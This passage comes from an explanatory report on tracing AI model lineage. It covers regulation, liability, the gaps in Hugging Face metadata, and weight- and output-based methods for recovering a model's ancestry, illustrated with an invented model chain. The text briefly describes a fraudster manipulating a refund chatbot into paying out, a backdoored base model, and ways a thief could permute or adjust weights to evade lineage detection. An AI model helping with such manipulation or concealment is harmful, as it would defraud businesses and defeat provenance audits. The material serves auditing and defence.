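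The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. These rules apply to a system and its purpose, so responsibility can move to a new company without any change to the weights.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose system and uses it to rank CVs. The company only writes a prompt template and sends job applications through an API, but under Article 25 of the Act it becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

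Kestrel could do the same by accident. Parcel Desk answers questions about shoes and refunds, which isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If Kestrel's warehouse manager gave Alder-Shop-Q4 new instructions and used it to shortlist applicants, Kestrel would become a high-risk provider. The chain of parents would stay the same, so the change would appear only in the deployment record, and only if that record stated what the system was for.

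Other cases are harder to classify. Staff in a personnel department might use a general assistant to summarize CVs and then start asking it to compare candidates. CERRE finds it unclear at what point the employer becomes a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers of high-risk systems. Agents make classification even harder, because an agent with access to a company's files may take on such a task when nobody has deployed it for that purpose.

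The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 gives the original provider some responsibility too. According to Mayer Brown, a provider that advertises a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses will be treated as intending those uses. Tillwise could protect itself by adding a sentence to Alder-Shop's model card that rules out using the model for recruitment.

Swapping the model underneath an approved system can also count as a *substantial modification*, which may require a new assessment and can make whoever swapped it the provider. If a vendor moves its recruitment software to a newer base model and the software's predictions change noticeably, CERRE expects the classification to depend partly on whether the original assessment anticipated the swap. A dated lineage record would at least show that the base model had changed. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for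 high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

### California's AB 2013 and a draft in Congress

California has a lower bar for treating a modifier as a developer. AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the developer of a generative AI system offered to Californians to post a summary of its training data. The law counts anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, with no compute threshold. A substantial modification is any new version or update that materially changes how the system functions or performs, including through fine-tuning.

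Composer 2 would clearly qualify, and so might Alder-Shop if Tillwise sold it in California, even though its adapter used a tiny fraction of Corrin's compute. A modifier has to describe, among other things, the sources or owners of its datasets and whether it used synthetic data. But the duty covers the data the developer itself used for training, and the law doesn't expressly require it to name the base model. Tillwise could fully describe its support transcripts and still leave readers with no way to find out what data Alder-Base was trained on. If it also named Alder-Base, readers could look up Corrin's summary.

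The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go beyond disclosure and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A lineage record can list the developers who worked on a model, but the law would still have to determine which of them is liable, and each way of choosing has a drawback. Choosing the original developer would make Corrin liable for fine-tuning it never saw. Choosing the last to change the weights would make mossbank liable, a volunteer who only rounded them. A test based on the size of the change would usually excuse Tillwise, even if its small adapter caused the problem.

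### Why ancestry doesn't prove who caused a harm

The Commission states that its guidelines don't apply to EU liability law. A model's provider may therefore owe nothing for a particular accident, while a company that isn't a provider may owe damages. Someone claiming compensation usually has to show that a defective product or somebody's carelessness caused the loss. A lineage record is evidence of who had the opportunity to introduce a fault, but it isn't enough to prove the claim.

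Suppose a fraudster talks Parcel Desk into paying 60,000 kroner in false refunds. Kestrel's investigators replay the fraudster's messages many times on each model, with the same instructions and a dummy payment system. Alder-Chat pays out in 4% of attempts, while Alder-Shop and Alder-Shop-Q4 each pay out in 32%. The record shows that Tillwise did the training that turned Alder-Chat into Alder-Shop, so suspicion falls on Tillwise.

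These rates also give an estimate of how likely it is that Tillwise's training made the difference. If the parent fails with probability p₀ and the child with probability p₁, then for a failure that has actually happened, the chance that the parent would not have failed is at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Here that is (32 − 4)/32, or 87.5%. If Alder-Chat had paid out in 20% of attempts, it would be 37.5%, and the test wouldn't show that the training more likely than not made the difference. To reach 50%, the child has to fail at least twice as often as its parent. The estimate assumes that the replay resembles the real conversation, which is generous for a model that its maker never meant to handle refunds.

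Even 87.5% isn't enough to make Tillwise liable. Tillwise may have warned its customers to have a person approve every refund over 500 kroner, and Kestrel may have switched that check off to save time. In that case, the fraud would have failed without Tillwise's training or if Kestrel had kept the check, so both companies contributed to it. A court would divide responsibility based on the warnings, the contracts and what each company could have foreseen.

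Many model licences also include terms meant to exclude the developer's liability. The MIT text in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability in contract, tort or otherwise. These terms may protect Moonshot against claims from companies that accept the licence, but they generally can't bind an injured person who never agreed to them.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closest to a rule for modified models. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as its manufacturer, but can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification didn't affect. This defense suits a car with new brakes better than a neural network, since full fine-tuning changes all the weights and leaves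 no part untouched.

A modifier's best defence may be to show that the unmodified parent fails in the same way just as often. The modifier needs the exact parent to show this, so a hash and a saved copy of the weights are useful to it as well as to the claimant. The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, so it wouldn't help the customer whom Parcel Desk refused 1,900 kroner. She would have to rely on her contract with Kestrel.

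Sometimes a model performs worse because another system that feeds into it has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how closely to watch them afterwards. The maker of the first system retrains it on newer patients, and it becomes more accurate. The second system's alarms then get worse, because its maker had tested it with scores that followed the old pattern. The second system's lineage record would still be complete and correct, since its weights and parents haven't changed since the hospital approved it. To find the cause, an investigator would need a record of which systems feed into which and when the first one changed.

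## How complete and accurate are existing lineage records?

The second hospital system had a complete and correct record, which is unusual. Most public records have gaps, and researchers have counted many of them on Hugging Face. The large studies mostly check whether a field has an entry and don't compare the named parent with the weights, so they provide much more evidence about completeness than about accuracy.

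### How many models name a parent?

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025. Of these, 568,496 (29.6%) had a `base_model` tag, and only 136,890 (7.1%) named a training dataset.

It is tempting to read 29.6% as the share of lineage on record, but the total includes models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name. A blank field is correct for Alder-Base and a gap for Alder-Shop-Q4, and the count treats the two alike. A real coverage rate would be

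coverage = derived models that name a parent / all derived models.

If every tag belongs to a derived model, coverage (the share of derived models that are tagged) is 29.6% divided by the share of all models that are derived. Coverage would be 59% if half of all models were derived and 33% if nine tenths were. Finding the true share of derived models would require tracing the origins of a random sample of untagged models.

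Many untagged models have no documentation. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on the site and found a model card for 67% of them. Since uploaders name the parent in the card, a model without a card will usually have no tag either. Combining the two studies implies that roughly 44% of the models with a card name a parent.

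A useful record also needs the reuse method, which is the step, such as fine-tuning or quantization, that links parent and child. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, found that more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields were empty across 317,133 language models. They trained classifiers to predict the missing labels from each model's tags and configuration file. This raised the number of chains they could trace by method from 31,795 to 131,788, and many merges that had looked like single steps turned out to belong to longer chains.

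Those extra chains rest on predictions by classifiers trained on records from uploaders who filled in the field. Uploaders who left it blank may work differently. The method also predicts only the type of step and does not name a missing parent.

Most downloads go to models with short histories. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) paid annotators to research 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Models derived two or more times received 7% of downloads. That figure is rough, since the shares given for individual methods in the second round add up to 16%.

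It also reflects downloads rather than the number of models. Longpre and colleagues note that automated software keeps downloading models from before 2023 that hardly anyone uses. The sample leaves out less popular models too, and a four-step chain like Kestrel's is more likely among those.

### Licences and model cards along the chain

Laufer and colleagues used the recorded links between models to draw family trees. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations. The base model has 18 direct children, 13 quantized copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of them, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. If the link from the base model to either of those two were missing, the tree would lose that model and all its descendants, whereas a missing link to a quantized copy usually removes only that copy.

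Across 320,065 parent-child model pairs, the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15%, or about 48,000 cases. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences, such as those for Llama and Gemma, towards permissive ones. The Gemma licence most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Google's restrictions on use.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. Part of the explanation may also be that uploaders pick a familiar licence without checking the parent model's. Some licence changes are legal, so the 15% figure is not a violation rate. For example, a developer can fine-tune an MIT model and release the result under Apache 2.0, as long as the original notice stays with it.

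Ajibode and colleagues looked for actual licence conflicts, such as a non-commercial parent with a commercial child. They classed 34.8% of the licence patterns they could trace as incompatible, and 36.8% after using a classifier to fill in the missing labels. The small difference is weak evidence that the missing labels matter little, since a classifier trained on the visible licences will tend to reproduce their mix.

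Jewitt and colleagues also checked whether models labelled with permissive licences included the licence text and copyright notice that those licences require to be passed on. Of 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, 171 (4.2%) had the full licence text and only 132 (3.2%) had both the text and a copyright notice. Of applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both. The difference may come from the sites' designs, as GitHub projects conventionally have a licence file, while Hugging Face records the licence mainly as metadata.

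The audit then followed the notices downstream, starting only from datasets and models that had complete ones.

| From | To | Kept the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Model trained on it | 16 of 58 (27.59%) |
| Model | Application that uses it | 121 of 2,104 (5.75%) |
| Any such dataset or model | Application (at least one notice kept) | 142 of 2,227 (6.38%) |

The test looked for the exact wording of the notice, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so it would miss a paraphrase. The application figures probably also overstate the number of breaches, because the researchers identified applications by code that loads a model. A program that fetches the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it arguably doesn't distribute a copy. But the figures still show that the information often isn't passed on.

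Developers often have no licence text to pass on because the model they build on doesn't include it. For example, the text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 907 of the applications in the study depend on, has an Apache 2.0 label but not the full licence text.

Model cards get shorter too. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models' cards contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A short card can still be adequate. If mossbank's card had just two correct lines, giving the parent's exact version and the quantization settings, a reader could find the rest on Tillwise's page, unless that page had disappeared or never included it.

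Disclosure of training data seems to be getting worse. According to Longpre and colleagues, the share of downloads that went to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Some of that fall may come from how they labelled derived models. Annotators considered only the data added in the latest step, so a quantized copy of a fully documented model, which adds no data, could count as "not disclosed". That category grew by 33 percentage points while quantized models grew from nothing to 12% of downloads, so this labelling rule could explain up to about a third of the growth.

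The rise of quantized models matters for lineage because many users now download a model from someone, like mossbank, who did none of its training. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models received over 22% of downloads in the latest year studied.

### What completeness scores measure

If a developer hasn't written an AI bill of materials, software can generate one from the model's page. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) did this for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, selected from a 2026 snapshot of 2,942,466 models. They used OWASP's generator, which writes CycloneDX files and scores each one out of 100.

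The average score was 54.31 and the best was 68.7. Every file had the fields that CycloneDX requires, such as a version and a serial number. Licences appeared in 73% of files, and datasets appeared in 39%. Nearly all the files had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than a placeholder.

The generator probably caused some of the gaps. The field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 files. Model cards were designed partly to describe intended use, so it seems unlikely that nobody had written anything about it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear.

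The bigger problem for lineage is that none of the fields in their results records a parent model. A file for Alder-Shop-Q4 that lists no ancestors could therefore score as well as one that lists all four with their hashes. A buyer who cares about ancestry should ask about the parent separately rather than rely on the total score.

### What producers publish and what users look for

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026), a survey by some of the researchers who studied the missing labels, helps explain the gaps. Between 15 April and 15 May 2026, the researchers surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub. About 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the invited users replied, so the respondents may well care more about documentation than most.

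Even in this group, only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of users had traced a model's ancestry past its immediate parent. These were the obstacles they reported:

| Obstacle | Producers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Creator didn't document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping adaptations | 36.0% | 24.2% |
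| No clear link from the later model to the earlier one | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format | 34.0% | 27.4% |

Only 22% of producers reported complete documentation for more than four fifths of their models. Nearly two thirds said time pressure often or always hindered documentation, while about a tenth said the same of proprietary details about the base model. That suggests time pressure causes many more gaps than secrecy does, though producers who hide a parent model are unlikely to admit it in a survey.

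Producers and users also disagreed about where information belongs, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of 20 kinds of information. For example, 67.5% of producers put training settings in the README file, while 42.0% of users expected them in a configuration file. Some of the disagreement may only be about terminology. The survey contrasts producers who put test scores in the README with users who look in the model card, but on Hugging Face the model card is the README. Location matters for lineage because the model tree leaves out a parent named only in the card's text.

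Users don't seem to be pressing for better records. Almost half of producers rated disclosure of the base model as critical when choosing a model, compared with a quarter of users. Only 6.3% of users listed hidden upstream models among their three main worries. Wrong entries are also likely to go uncorrected, because people mostly trust the tag. Among producers, 60% checked a base model through the site's metadata, and 24% audited it manually or inspected the weights.

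The most popular models have more documentation, but its quality is uneven. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models as of 11 January 2026 and found a model card for 498 of them. About 75% of the 500 had some safety information. The amount depended on who made the model, while downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The study measured safety information by counting keywords, so even a vague warning about bias counted.

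They argue more broadly that a model card can inform people but can't set rules or establish who is responsible, so it must be used with a use policy and a licence. They propose a new card with a "heritage" section, where developers would name the upstream models that shaped their own, including through synthetic data. Brevik AI could list Quill there. But if the section is optional, developers short of time will probably leave it as empty as the existing fields.

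### How errors get into the record

The table gives eight causes of bad records, with a case from the Alder chain for each. Some of the cases are new.

| Cause | Example | Remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional field | Mossbank leaves `base_model` blank | Quantization software fills it in | The software may see only a local folder name |
| Copied template | Mossbank reuses Tillwise's card, which names Alder-Chat as the parent | The site flags cards that match another model's | Honest copies often share most of their text |
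| Re-upload | Someone posts Alder-Base under a new name, with no parent | The site compares file hashes | A change of file format changes the hash |
| Renamed or deleted repository | Halden University deletes Alder-Norsk | Permanent identifiers, and a page that stays up after deletion | Without the weights, nobody can test the link |
| Changed revision | The card points to Tillwise's July weights instead of June's | Record the parent's hash at download | Hard to add later if nobody kept the file |
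| Partly credited merge | A merge of three models lists only Alder-Chat | Merging software publishes its recipe | Earlier merges inside the parents stay hidden |
| Private checkpoint | Tillwise skips a version it never released | An entry with a hash but no download | Outsiders can't check it |
| Deliberate omission | Brevik leaves out Quill | Signed evidence from the training run, or tests of the finished model | Brevik can refuse to provide the evidence, and tests can be inconclusive |

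A copied template is more misleading than a blank field. If mossbank reuses Tillwise's card unchanged, Alder-Shop-Q4 appears to be a child of Alder-Chat and a sibling of Alder-Shop. The entry looks complete and Alder-Chat is an ancestor, so an investigator has little reason to doubt it. But anyone searching for copies affected by the refund fault in Tillwise's June weights would miss Alder-Shop-Q4.

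Some evidence suggests that templates shape models' metadata. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent have metadata more similar to each other's than to the parent's. Shared training software could produce that pattern if it writes similar metadata for every model it publishes.

Dataset names in model cards are often broken. When Jewitt and colleagues tried to match 12,514 of them to datasets on the site, 2,321 (19%) had no match. Some left out the account name, and others may have referred to datasets that had since been renamed, deleted or made private. The names of parent models could fail in the same ways.

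A simple automatic check could confirm that the parent is older than the child. It would catch some reversed links, but not when both models were on Hugging Face before 2 March 2022, because the site began recording creation dates that day and gave that date to everything it already hosted. A re-upload can also be newer than models made from the original.

Having software fill in the record, as some training tools already do in part, is probably the best first step, since it saves the time that producers say they lack. But a mistake in a popular tool will appear in every record the tool writes.

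### From single links to whole chains

Suppose each link is recorded correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Four links connect Alder-Base to Alder-Shop-Q4, so the chance that the whole chain is right is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656,

or about 66%. A chain of eight links, as long as any that ModSleuth found, would be fully traceable 43% of the time. To get 95% of four-link chains right, each link would have to be correct 98.7% of the time.

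The 0.9 figure is only an example, and it is high. If half of all models on Hugging Face have a parent, then 59% of those have one recorded. Even if every recorded parent is correct, a four-link chain is complete only about 12% of the time.

A broken chain can still be useful. With links that are 90% reliable, someone who starts at Alder-Shop-Q4 and works upwards will correctly identify

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.1

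of its four ancestors on average before the first error. What happens next depends on the kind of error. At a blank field the search stops, and the investigator knows that something is missing. A wrong name sends the search into another family, where every later link may be perfectly correct.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same person, company or piece of software often produces many records. Data from Erfan and colleagues suggest this too. In their sample, 27% of files lacked a licence, 61% a dataset and 87% a link to a paper. If these gaps were independent, about 14% of files would lack all three, but 19% did.

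The licence audit by Jewitt and colleagues supports this. They found 27 applications that depended on a dataset and a model that both had complete notices, and 12 of these applications (44%) kept both. That is far higher than the 5.75% of model notices that were kept overall, although the sample is small.

The share of four-link chains that are fully traceable depends on how errors cluster, even if the average accuracy of a link stays at 90%. If all the errors fall in the same 10% of chains, making every link in those chains wrong, the other 90% are fully traceable. If no chain has more than one error, each of the four links is wrong in a different 10% of chains, which leaves 60% fully traceable. Every other pattern gives a share between 60% and 90%.

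For a milder case, suppose half of all chains come from careful developers, whose links are right 99% of the time, and half from careless ones, whose links are right 81% of the time. The average is still 90%, and the traceable share is

(0.99⁴ + 0.81⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.70.

On average, a little over 66% of chains are complete, but the rate varies widely between developers. About 96% of careful developers' chains are complete, compared with 43% of careless developers' chains. An auditor who checked a few chains from a careful developer would learn very little about the rest.

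One wrong record can also break many chains at once. Suppose a thousand models descend from Alder-Norsk, and Halden named the wrong parent for it. That mistake breaks all thousand chains back to Alder-Base, even if every other uploader was accurate. When Corrin Labs announces the backdoor in Alder-Base, a search for its descendants will miss Alder-Norsk and the thousand models descended from it. It makes sense to check the records of models with many descendants first, since correcting one of them can repair many chains.

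## Can ancestry be recovered when the record is missing or false?

If Halden University names the wrong parent for Alder-Norsk, an examiner may still be able to detect the error, because the model consists of Corrin's weights plus the changes from Halden's training. Inferring a model's ancestry from its weights or behaviour is called *lineage recovery*.

How well an examiner can recover ancestry depends mostly on what they can see. Comparing two models' weights often shows clearly whether they are related. Output probabilities provide less evidence, and text alone provides the least. At every level of access, it is easier to establish that two models are related than to work out which came first or whether a generation is missing between them.

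### Building a family tree from weights

MoTHer, the method that Horwitz and colleagues published with their definition of a model tree, takes a collection of undocumented models and arranges them into trees. It has four steps:

1. Group the models into families. Models that started from different random weights end up far apart, while descendants of one base stay fairly close to it.
2. Measure the distance between every two models in a family.
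3. Estimate which model in each pair came first.
4. Find the tree that connects the whole family at the lowest total cost.

For full fine-tuning, the distance between models u and v is the average size of the difference between their weights over all L layers:

d(u, v) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖.

In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of links between two models. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the rank of the difference between two weight matrices is a more precise measure. If two companies each merge a rank-16 adapter into Alder-Chat, the difference between each result and Alder-Chat has rank at most 16, but the difference between the two results can have rank 32.

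Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. For that, MoTHer uses *kurtosis*, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])².

Here w is a weight, μ is the average weight in its layer, and E is the average over the layer. MoTHer adds up the kurtosis of the layers it examines. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises during pretraining and falls during fine-tuning, with few reversals, so a fine-tuned model should have lower kurtosis than its parent. They suggest that broad data pushes the weights towards more varied values than a narrow task needs. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but none of these changed as consistently.

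The weight of an arrow from one model to another is the distance between them, plus a penalty of 30% of the average distance if kurtosis indicates the opposite direction. Take Alder-Norsk, Alder-Chat and Alder-Shop, with invented distances of 5 between Norsk and Chat, 2 between Chat and Shop, and 6 between Norsk and Shop. If kurtosis falls at each step of the true chain, from Norsk to Chat to Shop, the chain's total weight is 5 + 2 = 7. The penalty is 1.3, so the tree with Alder-Chat as the parent of both others has a total of 8.3, and every other tree has a higher total. Larger families have too many possible trees to list, so MoTHer finds the tree with the lowest total using the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which picks the lowest-weight arrow into each model and then breaks any loops.

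Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on families of image models, counting a link as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy ranged from 83% for a collection that mixed LoRA with full fine-tuning to 100% for LoRA adapters of varying rank. Guessing would get about 5%. Accuracy was 79% on a deeper tree of 121 models. Quantizing half the models lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and deleting 90% of the weights lowered it by four points. MoTHer also got three of the four links right among five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

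Merges don't fit into a tree, but they leave traces in the weights. In a small experiment, Horwitz and colleagues took three image models, averaged them in pairs, and fine-tuned the results. Comparing weights identified both parents every time, though there were only three candidates.

The method's weakest assumption is that the examiner already knows what kind of training each model had. Halden's continued pretraining is hard to classify because it used the same method as pretraining but on text in a single language. An examiner who classifies it wrongly will apply the kurtosis rule in the wrong direction and may identify Alder-Norsk as the parent of Alder-Base. That would be a serious mistake in a backdoor investigation because it would suggest that the fault began with Halden.

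### Comparing two models when one may be disguised

Often the question is whether two particular models are related. If nobody has tried to hide the relationship, the *cosine similarity* of their weights is usually enough to tell. This measure treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for no relation.

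A thief can defeat a cosine similarity comparison of weights without harming the model. Many layers multiply their input by a matrix W_in to produce hidden values, then multiply those values by W_out to return them to the original format. Reordering the hidden values changes both matrices but not the output. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports that when this was done to fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, their cosine similarity to the base fell by more than 90%.

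They avoid the problem by comparing the product M = W_out W_in. If the matrix P does the reordering, then

(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in,

because PᵀP is the identity matrix I. The product is therefore the same before and after the disguise. But training also gives unrelated models a similar pattern along the diagonal of M, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal and d is the width of the matrix. They call the result, scaled to length 1, a *centered residual signature*. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the signatures of matching layers. In tests on small language models, the subtraction cut the average similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

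Meta's Llama-2-7B was the base model for the first comparisons, in which its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another fine-tune, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which was trained much further, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored at most 0.0004. In the tests on small models, the lowest-scoring descendant, which had 70% of its weights removed, scored 0.855, while distilled students averaged 0.002. The method therefore distinguishes copied weights from copied behaviour very well, but it cannot identify a distillation teacher such as Quill.

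The score can only compare models with the same depth and width. It is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. In one attack on a small network, Thakur and Khoury adjusted the weights to lower the score. Lowering it to the level of an unrelated model made the network's error only 1.5% worse, and pushing it reliably below that level made the error 12% worse. If this holds for large models, a thief could hide a model's origin with little loss in performance.

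A thief may also be able to disguise a model, without changing what it computes, by reordering the channels that run through the whole network. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating these channels would destroy the score, but they argue that rotation would change what ordinary models compute, since each channel has its own scaling factor. That argument doesn't cover reordering, because the thief can reorder the scaling factors to match. An examiner could probably undo the reordering by lining up the two models' embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each token, provided the thief had kept the vocabulary.

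**Cisco's Model Provenance Kit** first compares two models' configuration files. If that is inconclusive, it loads the weights and combines five signals into one score. The signals are the geometry between tokens in the embedding table, the size of each token's row in that table, the normalization layers, how each layer's overall magnitude varies with depth, and the cosine similarity of sampled weights. A score of 0.70 or more counts as a match. The tool can also search a database of about 150 base models for the most likely ancestor.

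Cisco reports that the tool made four errors on 111 pairs of models. All four seem to be real links that it missed, because they involved models that had been drastically shrunk by distillation or given an entirely new vocabulary. If so, the tool found no false links among the 56 unrelated pairs, but with so few pairs, the true rate of false links could still be about 5%.

Cisco also states that the first stage classes two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical. This is hard to reconcile with its own definition of descent, which rejects matching architecture as evidence, although the tool did correctly separate Open LLaMA from Llama-2. The scores from the weights are better evidence for accusing a developer.

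**Knowledge-evolution attestation.** Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, combine weights with behaviour. Given a parent P, a suspected child C and the weights θ₀ that the parent itself started from, they build an artificial third model:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

The third model should contain roughly what the child lost or changed during fine-tuning. If the child descends from the parent, its knowledge and the third model's should add up to the parent's. To check this, the researchers ask all three models the same 300 questions, collect five answers to each, and convert the answers into lists of numbers. A small network, trained on pairs with known ancestry, then combines the child's list with the third model's and compares the result with the parent's.

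The method recognized 97% of true links in a Llama 3.1 family and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. For a Qwen2.5 family, the figures were 99% and 1%. The method's scores also roughly indicate how closely two models are related. Among image classifiers, scores were typically 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and grandchild, and below 0.2 for unrelated models.

Distillation makes ancestry harder to detect. Shang and colleagues copied an image classifier's behaviour into a smaller network with a different structure. They detected 76% of the links when the copy was 65% accurate, and 36% when it was 49% accurate. They describe the first result as almost perfect detection, which overstates it, since they missed 24% of the links. Heavy pruning also hides the link, especially in language models, but it damages the model.

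### Using output probabilities: TRACE-Edge

A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model may get only API access to the finished model. If the API returns the probabilities that the model assigns to a given text, the company can try TRACE-Edge, a method from Ogawa and colleagues. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples and that later models usually inherit some of this increase.

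Let x be a prompt and y a known answer made up of |y| tokens. The examiner supplies both and calculates how well model m predicts the answer:

S_m(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σᵢ log p_m(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

This is the average log-likelihood per token. It is always zero or negative, and values closer to zero are better. For each fine-tuning task τ, the examiner has a set P_τ of example prompts and answers. The change from a possible parent f to model m is

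δ_τ(f → m) = (1/|P_τ|) Σ [S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y)],

where the sum runs over the examples in P_τ. Swapping the two models changes the sign of every δ, which gives the method its sense of direction. From parent to child, there should be a large gain on the one task the child trained on and almost no change elsewhere. From child to parent, the same task shows a large loss.

The score for a possible link rewards this pattern:

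s(f → m) = δ₍₁₎ − max(δ₍₂₎, |δ_min|).

Here δ₍₁₎ and δ₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest changes, and δ_min is the lowest. If f is m's grandparent, two tasks should show gains, so δ₍₂₎ reduces the score. If f is a sibling, f has training that m lacks, so one task shows a loss and δ_min reduces the score.

For example, suppose another company fine-tuned Alder-Chat on contracts to make Alder-Law, and an examiner wants to find the parent of Alder-Shop. These are invented average log-likelihoods for three tasks:

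| Model | Conversations | Support transcripts | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-Norsk | −2.0 | −2.4 | −2.2 |
| Alder-Chat | −1.5 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| Alder-Shop | −1.6 | −1.6 | −2.2 |
| Alder-Law | −1.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

The changes from Alder-Chat to Alder-Shop are −0.1, +0.7 and 0, so the score is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The score from Alder-Norsk to Alder-Shop is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, because Alder-Shop improves on Alder-Norsk at two tasks. The score from Alder-Law to Alder-Shop is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and the score from Alder-Shop to Alder-Chat is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. TRACE-Edge computes these scores for every ordered pair and uses the same algorithm as MoTHer to find the tree with the highest total score. Here it correctly makes Alder-Chat the child of Alder-Norsk and the parent of Alder-Shop and Alder-Law.

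The formula scores a model's grandparent above its parent whenever the gain from the earlier training is more than twice the gain from the later training. If Brevik's training had improved the conversation score by 2.0 and Tillwise's had improved the transcript score by only 0.5, Alder-Norsk would score 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 as the parent of Alder-Shop, while Alder-Chat, the true parent, would score 0.5. Ogawa and colleagues noticed that one of their tasks, a set of maths problems, produced far larger gains than the others, which may account for some of their errors.

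They tested the method on 25 trees, most with seven models, built from Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion weights. *Held-out examples* in the table are similar texts that the models had not trained on.

| Method | Correct parents, using the training examples | Correct parents, using held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| Tree built from next-token agreement | 62.0% | 50.7% |
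| Naming the root as every model's parent | 31.7% | 31.7% |

Picking a parent at random would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. Always naming the root would be right 31.7% of the time, so that is the fairer comparison. TRACE-Set, a simpler method by the same researchers, lists the tasks on which each model clearly beats the root and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter. It requires someone to choose a threshold, whereas TRACE-Edge has nothing to tune.

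The drop with held-out examples matters because developers often keep their training data private. Tillwise would probably not hand over its customers' support transcripts, so the examiner would have to use similar ones. The results then vary a lot. With held-out examples, TRACE-Edge found only 23.3% of parents on the trees built from Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than it would have found by naming the root every time.

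The method also makes several assumptions about the models:

- The examiner knows every task that anyone in the tree used for fine-tuning.
- Every model in the tree is available, including unpublished ones.
- Each model has one parent, so there are no merges.
- The examiner knows the root. Estimating it instead lowers TRACE-Edge's accuracy from 74.0% to 71.0%, or from 55.8% to 47.5% with held-out examples.

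These assumptions are hard to meet for a model of unknown origin. If Alder-Chat were missing from the collection, TRACE-Edge would still assign Alder-Shop a parent from the remaining models, because every model except the root must have one. Anyone who can run the models on their own computer also has the weights, and comparing weights found every link in the same 25 trees, though not its direction. TRACE-Edge is most useful to a customer who knows what training a contractor was supposed to do and wants to check that the contractor started from the right model.

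### When the examiner sees only text

Many APIs return no probabilities, but an examiner can still compare what two models write. The main difficulty is deciding how much similarity is suspicious. Ogawa and colleagues describe a method that Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena used to address this in 2025, called *model provenance testing*. The examiner gives the suspect and its possible parent the same prompts and measures how often they choose the same next token. The examiner then repeats the comparison with *control models*, which are known to be unrelated, to find out how often unrelated models agree.

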